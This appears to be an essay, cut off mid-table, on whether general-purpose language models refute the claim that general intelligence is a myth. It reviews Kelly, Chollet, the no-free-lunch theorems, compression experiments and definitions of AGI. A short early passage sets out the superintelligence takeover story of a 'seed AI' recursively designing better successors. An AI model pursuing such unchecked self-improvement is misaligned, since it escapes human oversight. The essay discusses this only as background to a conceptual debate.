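# Do general-purpose language models refute the claim that general intelligence is a myth?

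## The claim that general intelligence is a myth, and the machines said to refute it

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to do well at many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and several companies aim to build a machine that has it, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some critics think general intelligence does not exist in humans or machines, because every mind is a collection of particular skills that suit particular problems. This view, the myth claim, had prominent advocates in 2017, when the best AI systems each did one thing. A single language model can now write software, translate, prove theorems and pass professional exams, and many people think such models refute the claim.

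### Kelly's five heresies

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017. Audiences at his talks kept asking whether computers would become so much smarter than people that they would take all the jobs and resources and drive humanity extinct. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were among those who thought this likely. Kelly argued that the scenario rests on five assumptions that nobody had evidence for, and he countered them with five "heresies" that he thought had more evidence.

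| | Assumption behind the takeover scenario | Kelly's heresy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| 2 | Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either |
| 3 | Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
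| 4 | Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly's claim that general intelligence is a myth rests on the first two heresies. In the first, he objected to treating intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius higher up and a future machine off the chart. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on such a scale. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but is dim in most other respects. Pocket calculators already beat people at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale.

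In the second heresy, Kelly wrote that human intelligence is a very specific kind that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and that it would sit in a corner of a map of all possible minds. Kelly also cited the engineering rule that a designer cannot optimize everything at once. A mind like a Swiss Army knife is possible, Kelly argued, but it would do a number of things only passably, and specialized agents would beat it at each. Kelly therefore expected hundreds of new kinds of artificial thinking, many of them better than people in some dimension and "none that will be general purpose". Kelly admitted at the end of the essay that all this could be wrong.

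François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, wrote later in 2017 that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and appealed to a theorem about problem-solving algorithms. He also wrote that all known intelligent systems are highly specialized, the octopus for being an octopus and the human for being human. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes this passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

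### AI in 2017, and why the claim mattered

AI's record at the time did look narrow. The celebrated system of the year played the board game Go. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained it from random play, with no human games to copy. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis counted the removal of hand-built features as a step toward generality. This did make the training method more general, but the trained program only took in the positions of black and white stones and produced a move and a forecast of the winner. It could not play chess or answer a question about Go.

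Other successes were also narrow. AI Index (2017), a project at Stanford University that tracks progress in the field, listed a program that classified skin cancers about as well as 21 dermatologists, and another that beat four top players at one form of poker. It warned that performance could collapse if the task changed even slightly. It gave the example of a person who can read Chinese characters, who probably also understands spoken Chinese, knows something of Chinese culture and can recommend a dish in a Chinese restaurant. In 2017 each of those abilities would have needed a very different AI system. Chatbots fell far short of human conversation. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the people behind the index, told MIT Technology Review that the field was a long way from artificial general intelligence.

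Fears of superintelligence depended on the opposite expectation. In the standard story, which Chollet was attacking, engineers build a "seed AI" that is slightly better than humans at solving problems in general. Designing AI systems is one such problem, so the machine designs a better successor, which designs a better one still, and human intelligence soon falls far behind. The step from solving problems to designing AI relies on the machine's ability being general. If a program surpasses people at Go, that is no reason to expect that it, or anything descended from it, will surpass them at computer science or military strategy. If general ability does not exist, there is no single quantity for this process to increase.

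Even so, the myth claim would not remove all grounds for the fear. A machine that specialized only in AI research might still start the loop, and it could build machines that specialized in other dangerous things. Kelly put the chance of a superhuman AI above zero and compared it with an asteroid strike. He supported work on making AI friendly but denied that the possibility should guide policy. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called Kelly's arguments unconvincing and described it as almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass human intelligence.

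Researchers were still making the claim years after the machines of 2017. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that the phrase is a name for human-level intelligence, which only appears general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). Two months later, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) asked whether humans are truly general and urged the field to pursue specialized systems that learn to exceed people at particular things.

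### What a general-purpose language model is

The supposed counterexamples are general-purpose language models. Each is a single neural network that developers train mainly to predict text, tune further, and then use for many different tasks without rebuilding it. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

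In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network processes a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the actual next token had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

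Predicting the next word is a single task, as playing Go is, but the text to be predicted covers nearly everything that people write about, so the task rewards many different skills. Continuing "17 × 6 =" correctly takes either arithmetic or a memory of the answer. Continuing a half-written computer program takes some representation of what the program is for. Because the task also rewards plain memorization, people still argue over how much of a given model's performance comes from skill and how much from memorization.

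A freshly pretrained network continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and reward it for responses that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, for answers that pass an automatic check. They also train it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. By the end of 2025, this later training and extra computation when the models are used accounted for a growing share of the improvement in leading models. That complicates the argument about generality, because a model that excels at mathematics after heavy training in mathematics looks a little more like the Go program.

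The user sets the task by writing a prompt, which may contain instructions, examples or documents. The model's weights don't change, so the same network can translate a contract or look for a bug, depending on the prompt. This is the clearest difference from the systems of 2017. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that gives it tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. The software executes the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes its next command.

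It matters whether people are calling a model general or the system built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Kelly expected engineers to combine many modes of thinking into "societies of mind", and a product that passed each request to a different specialist program would fit that forecast well. A single network that does the work of many specialists is harder to reconcile with Kelly's view.

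Most of the evidence about such networks comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so guessing earns about 25%. By late 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU and above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Other benchmarks require a model to repair real software, and a program scores the repair by running tests on it.

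A high score can mislead in three ways. The questions may have been in the training data, a problem called contamination. Results on tidy test problems also often overstate how useful a system is in ordinary work. The third way is less obvious, and the example of the Chinese reader illustrates it. When a person passes a law exam, we infer abilities that the exam didn't test, because in people those abilities tend to occur together. Researchers have to find out whether they also occur together in a language model.

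### What a counterexample would have to be

The myth claim is that nothing is generally intelligent. No number of specialized machines could prove this, but one generally intelligent machine would disprove it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper drew attention to this asymmetry. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, nobody can conclusively verify that all swans are white, and failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. Chollet's remark about the specialized systems of 2017 was likewise inconclusive evidence. Kelly's second heresy is even easier to refute, because it joins a statement about humans to a forecast about AIs. A single general-purpose machine would falsify the forecast, and therefore the heresy as Kelly worded it, even if Kelly was right about humans.

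The answer then depends on what counts as general. If a general intelligence must succeed in every possible environment, no human qualifies and no machine will. By that standard general intelligence is a myth, but this is no reassurance about AI, because a machine could be dangerous without being general in that sense. A very low standard doesn't help either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term "general-purpose" to AI that can perform a variety of tasks, and so includes programs that predict the structures of many classes of biological molecules. Such machines exist, but they don't refute Kelly, who had already allowed for the Swiss Army knife. Kelly ruled out a mind that does a great many things as well as the specialists do.

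Most people who think the question is settled use humans as the standard. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. They looked for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They added that no person is perfect or masters everything, so nobody should demand this of a machine. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, quotes Chen's conclusion: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

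That sentence is a conditional, and a follower of Kelly can accept it while denying that humans have general intelligence. The four scholars knew this. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes the passage in which they call the view that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans, coherent and interesting, and then set it aside. So even if their argument is sound, it does not refute the claim that general intelligence is a myth. To refute it, someone must either show that humans have general intelligence or specify a kind of generality that a machine can have in its own right. The conditional does remove much of the comfort that people drew from the claim in 2017, though, because a machine with a human's range and greater skill would be alarming whether or not that range counted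 as general.

Two other comments on the *Nature* article concern what would qualify as general intelligence. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table, a stored list of answers to every possible input, could match any typed performance without being intelligent. This challenges the word "intelligence" more than the word "general", which Kelly and Chollet mainly disputed. Daniel Story noticed that the article starts from a system able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do and later dismisses the demand for bodily skill as bias in favor of humans, so its standard changes partway through.

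The meaning of "general intelligence" varies more in the wider debate, and at least nine senses are in use. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two that people often confuse. One is psychologists' "g", which refers to the correlation among human abilities, and the other is capability in every domain. The post points out that "g" does not imply that humans have the second.

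- Universal intelligence, the strongest, is the ability to do well across all computable environments, meaning every world whose behavior some computer program could generate.
- Breadth is the number and variety of tasks that a system performs well.
- In-context learning means performing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights.
- Skill-acquisition efficiency is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, so that a quick learner with few skills can rank above a slow one with many.
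- A general factor is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of what scores on different tests have in common, and researchers look for one where they find a positive manifold, the pattern in which all the scores correlate positively.
- Transfer is the effect of training on one kind of task on performance at another kind, which may be positive or negative.
- Some people mean that intelligence has a single dimension, so that one mind simply has more of it than another, and this is the sense that Kelly's first heresy attacks.
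- Robustness is freedom from brittleness, which is failure on a problem only slightly different from ones the system solves, and from a jagged profile, in which high peaks of skill stand beside gaps that a human would not have.
- Physical skill, together with skill in games and simulated worlds, is the ability to perceive and act in surroundings that respond, and a model could have every exam-room ability and still lack it.

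## General or universal: the argument that no problem solver is good at everything

The myth claim is easiest to defend when "general" means universal, because there is a theorem that sounds very like it. Chollet relied on that theorem in 2017. In the passages that MIRI quotes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than chance.
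2. A method that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others, so every successful method is specialized for some class of problems.
3. Human intelligence is a problem-solving method, and an AI's intelligence would be one too.
4. So neither is general.

Chollet added that intelligence, in this sense, "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". The mathematics is sound, but the word "specialized" is ambiguous. It can mean that a mind is good at one thing, as a Go program is, or only that the mind would fail at some problem.

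### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reviews a family of theorems called "no free lunch" theorems. Some concern learners, which are procedures that see some labeled examples and then guess the labels of others. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen examples right, on average, over all possible yes-or-no problems. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that satisfy certain conditions perform equally well on average over all search and optimization problems.

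Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, are each labeled yes or no, which makes eight possible labelings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and guesses the label of C. One learner, the copier, guesses that C has the same label as B. Another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C | Copier's guess for C | Contrarian's guess for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
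| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| yes | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and all 16 possible rules for guessing C from the labels of A and B get the same score. Once a learner knows those two labels, exactly two labelings remain, and they differ only on C, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other.

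The tie depends on counting all eight labelings equally. If the all-yes and all-no labelings instead have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each, the copier is right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian one-third. The copier does better because its rule, which hasn't changed, fits the more probable labelings.

Another version of the theorem does not rely on an average over problems. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly. No learner is therefore good at everything, and this holds regardless of how common each problem is. Whether it matters in practice depends on whether anyone ever encounters such tasks.

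### Yudkowsky's reply

Counting all possibilities equally is a very strong assumption, though it sounds neutral. It implies that nobody could learn anything from experience. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence of one million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next element is as likely to be 0 as 1, and the first million observations don't help predict it.

In the MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that the real world has patterns, unlike a random draw from all possible problems, and that some methods can exploit many more of those patterns than others. He illustrates this with methods for predicting a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, comes close to 0.73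 for the same coin within a couple of hundred flips, and would approach 0.07 just as readily for a coin with that bias. A person is more general still. If the flips repeat the cycle heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads each time, while a person sees the cycle and predicts nearly every flip.

Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top of this series. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight, so it would eventually pick up any pattern that a short program can generate. No real computer could carry it out. But the series still gives "more general" a clear meaning without requiring any method to win everywhere, and the more general methods lose little even when the coin is fair and there is no pattern to find.

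Yudkowsky accepts much of Chollet's premise. He agrees that people would stop functioning in a universe where the future had no compact relation to the past. But they can function on the Moon, where evolution never prepared them to live, because induction from past experience still works there. So human intelligence is specialized for worlds with patterns, and the only world we have is one of those. Yudkowsky also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and its use to show limits on AI "not a promising sign".

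This reply leaves open the possibility that each field has its own patterns, so that whatever helps a learner with images is useless for speech or airline schedules. Every field would then need its own specialist, and Chollet would be right in practice even though the theorem did not prove it. To rule this out, someone has to show that very different kinds of data have enough in common for one learner to handle them.

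### Do different kinds of data share structure?

Goldblum and colleagues approached this through Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. The program can be short if the string has a pattern, but otherwise it has to spell the string out. Nearly all possible strings are patternless. Among strings of *n* bits, the proportion with a program at least *k* bits shorter than *n* is at most 2^(1−*k*), so no more than one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Goldblum and colleagues used this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of random labels.

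Real data are not uniformly random. The researchers used an ordinary compression program to shrink a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. If the reviews were a uniformly random draw, the probability of such a result would have more than a billion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. This shows only that the reviews aren't noise, which nobody doubted, so the next experiment is more informative. The researchers took networks designed for images, with built-in assumptions about neighboring pixels, and trained them on tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays. Each column of a table became one pixel, so neighboring pixels had no special relation to each other. The networks still predicted well, and their preference for simple solutions accounted for almost all of that success.

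They found the same bias toward simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas (multiplying *i* by *i* + 2, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15) and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew more complex, and the largest version favored simple sequences more than a much smaller one did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, were far more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones. These networks are therefore partly suited to a patterned world before training begins.

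This evidence supports the idea of a general learning method but doesn't yet show a general mind, because the image networks needed separate training for each table. As with AlphaGo Zero, a general method produced narrow systems.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested single networks with fixed weights. Any system that predicts data can also compress it. Arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability *p*, so a symbol predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one predicted with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the penalty that pretraining minimizes. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained on websites, books and code, to compress a gigabyte each of text, small grayscale image patches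 and recorded speech. They compared it with gzip, a general-purpose program, and with PNG and FLAC, which engineers designed for images and sound. All the methods worked on pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 |
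| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| PNG | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla beat the image format on images and the audio format on speech. (The paper's abstract gives better figures, 43.4% and 16.4%, which do not match its detailed results.) Some images or recordings might have been on the web as text, but Delétang and colleagues thought this unlikely. They attribute the result to in-context learning, since the weights stayed fixed and the model had to pick up the statistics of each piece as it went along. The small network performed as one would expect of a specialist on Chollet's view. It compressed Wikipedia very well but did so badly on other data that it more than doubled the size of the files. Neither Chinchilla nor any other compressor shrank the random data,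 which illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem.

These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save by compressing one gigabyte of data. That matters to engineers and to anyone who thinks a good explanation of data should be short, but it matters less to whether one trained network can predict different kinds of data.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that the earlier work used 8-bit audio, whose quality is so low that almost nobody distributes it. They tested Llama 2, a text-trained model with 7 billion weights, on a wider range of recordings. It compressed less than FLAC on every collection except two 8-bit ones. On 16-bit speech from the source that Delétang and colleagues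 had used, FLAC compressed the files by a factor of 1.74 and Llama 2 by 1.64. On 24-bit commercial music, FLAC achieved a factor of 1.63, while Llama 2 barely compressed the files, at 1.07. Llama 2 is smaller than Chinchilla, but that is probably not the main reason for its poor results, because the same Llama 2 had beaten FLAC on speech in the 2023 tests.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) studied networks with only millions of weights. Networks trained on text, images and sound together compressed all three well, nearly as well as networks trained on one kind alone. They failed to beat standard compression programs on a kind of data missing from their training. So different kinds of data share enough structure for one network to handle them with little loss of compression. Handling a kind it never trained on is harder, and the evidence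 that large language models can do it is good for images and patchy for sound.

### Universal intelligence as a formula

If problems should not all count equally, someone has to choose the weights. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who also worked on the compression study, had proposed a choice ten years before Chollet's essay. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

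Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which may be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description.
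- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the score. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They note that intelligence tests already reward following this principle. The correct answer to a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

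The formula ranks some agents as one would hope. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would outscore it, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would rank. Because much of the brain is set up for the human senses, they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score as well as we do.

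They also replied in advance to the argument Chollet would make. Critics had told them that the no-free-lunch theorem made universal intelligence impossible, and they answered that the theorem does not apply because they do not weight environments equally. That answer is correct, but it makes their measure depend on the weights. The weights are based on the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, or "reference machine" in their terms. Changing the machine changes the number of prediction mistakes only by a constant, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), but it can enormously change the scores of agents that act. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI scores close to the minimum under an unfavorable choice of machine, and that any computable agent can score close to the maximum under some choice.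 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

No one can measure a machine's score directly, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to construct a practical version and called the task "not straightforward", because even the full definition can only be approached in the limit. The measure is most useful here as a definition that makes universality a matter of degree, whereas in Chollet's argument a system is either universal or not.

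### LeCun against Hassabis

The dispute of December 2025 was largely about which of these ideas the word "general" refers to. LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" and argued that human generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which he said "we suck" at because playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and human memory is too small for that. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports.

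Hassabis conceded the practical point of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that a general architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and foundation models (large AI models that serve many purposes) as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. He thought the remarkable thing about chess was that people had invented it at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

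LeCun's example seems weak to me as an argument about range. Chess programs beat every human, which shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but not that they can do only a few kinds of thing. Hassabis's argument has a weakness too, because being able to run any program is very different from being able to find the right one. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody calls it intelligent for that. The claim about AI models also needs qualifying. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and can only take in a limited length of text, so they fall short of a Turing machine even when they write out their reasoning. External memory would narrow that gap, but the claim would then be about a larger system than the model.

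### The case for dropping the word

Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, set out the skeptical side at length. They defend five positions:

1. Humans do not have general intelligence in any meaningful sense.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither companies nor academics agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions of AGI are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", and promising ways to get there are learning from unlabeled data and building world models, which simulate how surroundings will behave.

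Definitions of AGI differ in two ways. Some require AI that can already do tasks, and others require AI that can learn to do them. They also differ in which tasks they cover: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so its definition is about doing important human tasks. Legg and Hutter's definition is also about doing tasks, but it covers everything computable.

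Goldfeder and colleagues then require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could perform strongly on so vast a set of tasks. They reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. Together, these objections mean that no possible machine could qualify, because a definition that covers everything is impossible to meet and one that covers less is not "really" general. That conclusion rests on a decision about how to use the word "general". They expected the complaint that this is mere semantics, and answered that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. That may be so, but we can't learn what a given machine can do by choosing a definition.

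Their answer to Hassabis is better. They deny confusing the two senses, and say that humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't concede, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems: "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". These limits do count against the claim that people could learn anything. The tiny fraction is weaker evidence, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn. A list of 300 yes-or-no questions has about 2 × 10^90 possible answer keys, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and almost all of them are noise that no learner could master. A blind spot matters when it contains something that can be learned, such as echolocation, which they mention, or the kind of chess that computers play.

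Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem in a new way. They argue that a system with finite energy that spreads its learning over infinitely many tasks has almost no energy for each, so a specialist will beat it. But the theorem doesn't involve limits on energy. The argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of learning, whereas a skill that serves a thousand tasks only has to be learned once. How much tasks can share varies from case to case, and Goldfeder and colleagues rightly point out that tasks sometimes interfere with one another during training. In the audio study, however, Long and colleagues trained one network on all their recordings without making it any larger, and it did about as well as separate networks for each collection, slightly worse on some and better on others.

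They propose replacing AGI with an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range, though they don't define "useful". They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They also expect it to consist of many specialized parts, and sum up their advice by saying that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. Still, a system that met their definition would have a wider range than any person, so Hassabis could reasonably call it general.

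### What a language model could show

No language model can refute the myth claim in its universal sense. If all possible problems count equally, the theorem determines the result in advance, and Chinchilla was bound to fail to compress random data. If simpler environments count for more, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, a model has some degree of universal intelligence, and it is reasonable to guess that one that can continue many kinds of simple pattern would score above Deep Blue. But nobody can calculate the score. Compression tests would be a poor substitute because they measure only prediction, whereas the formula measures how well an agent acts.

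Hassabis's sense, the capacity to learn anything computable given enough resources, is nearly as hard to test, because a success shows only that a model has learned one more thing, and a failure can always be blamed on too little time, memory or data.

Language models are evidence about a more modest sense of "general", the ability to handle a wide range of the patterned problems that the world contains. The right thing to test for this ability is a single network with fixed weights, and it can fail, as Llama 2 did on high-quality music. Such music has plenty of structure, so a text-trained model is not automatically good at everything with a pattern in it. But Chinchilla's success with images is evidence against the step in Chollet's argument from "not good at everything" to "highly specialized". The no-free-lunch theorem applies equally to a program that only plays Go and to a network that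 translates, writes software and compresses photographs. It therefore cannot explain the difference that most people have in mind when they call the network general.

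## Breadth: one model that performs many unlike tasks

That difference is mostly one of breadth, which depends more on the variety of tasks than on their number. A pocket calculator that accepts eight-digit numbers can answer about 10^16 multiplication questions, but they all require the same procedure, so nobody thinks the calculator is broad. Quality matters too, since Kelly's Swiss Army knife was broad but only passable at each task.

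### The first claims, in 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave it new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and it solved enough of them that they called it an early and still incomplete form of AGI. Much of their evidence consisted of individual examples, which are good evidence of range but don't show how often the model would fail.

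Later that year, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas, at Google, and Norvig, at Stanford, went further, claiming in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models already had the most important parts of AGI. They listed five kinds of generality. The models covered any topic that people write about online, and they did many kinds of task, from summarizing to customer support. Some handled images and sound as well as text. The models worked in dozens of languages, and could translate between pairs for which the training data contained no example translations. They could also learn a new task from the prompt.

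The language models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought these flaws did not disqualify the models from being general, just as ENIAC (1945) was the first general-purpose electronic computer despite being slow and unreliable by later standards. In their view, a general system can do tasks that its designers never thought of, so a system trained for ten tasks chosen in advance is still narrow.

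They admitted that exam results overstated the models' depth. Developers often tuned a model to the exact types of question on a test, and the models that passed law and medical exams were not fit to practice law or medicine. In 2023 the models could clearly perform many kinds of task, but it was doubtful how deep their abilities went, so Kelly could reasonably have called GPT-4 a very good Swiss Army knife.

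### The argument in *Nature*

Models were much stronger by the time Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, claimed depth as well as range. Their argument runs like this:

1. A general intelligence is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Humans are the model case of general intelligence, so nobody should demand of a machine what individual humans lack.
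3. Behavior is the evidence for general intelligence, in machines as in people.
4. Current models behave in ways that would lead us to credit a person with general intelligence.
5. So current models have it.

They don't offer an exact threshold for general intelligence. People recognize clear cases without one, and a calculator clearly doesn't qualify despite its superhuman arithmetic. They draw a rule of fair comparison from the human case. As Johnson explains, the rule also means that a general intelligence need not work as a brain does or surpass people. Humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and nobody considers them less general for it.

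Chen and colleagues use the same rule to dismiss several complaints about language models, including that they learn slowly and have no bodies. They answer the complaint about hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, by saying that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Commenters on the Daily Nous article thought this reply dismissed the problem too quickly. One argued that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, while a model's errors are unpredictable. If so, people and models differ in reliability, which matters for breadth because a system performs a task well only if it does so dependably.

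The behavioral evidence comes in three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that current models meet the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement for general intelligence because few humans meet it.

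Conversation is the weakest of this evidence, because we tend to assume that fluent sentences come from an intelligent source. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned of this "Chauncey Gardiner effect", named after a film character whom people take seriously only because he looks the part. The expert tier is harder to pass through fluency alone, because graders can check whether a proof is correct.

### A current model, field by field

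Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, nine months after the *Nature* article. The table compares its results with the previous version's on ten tests from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. All figures are percentages.

| Field | Test | Version 5.2 | Version 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1 | 32.4 |
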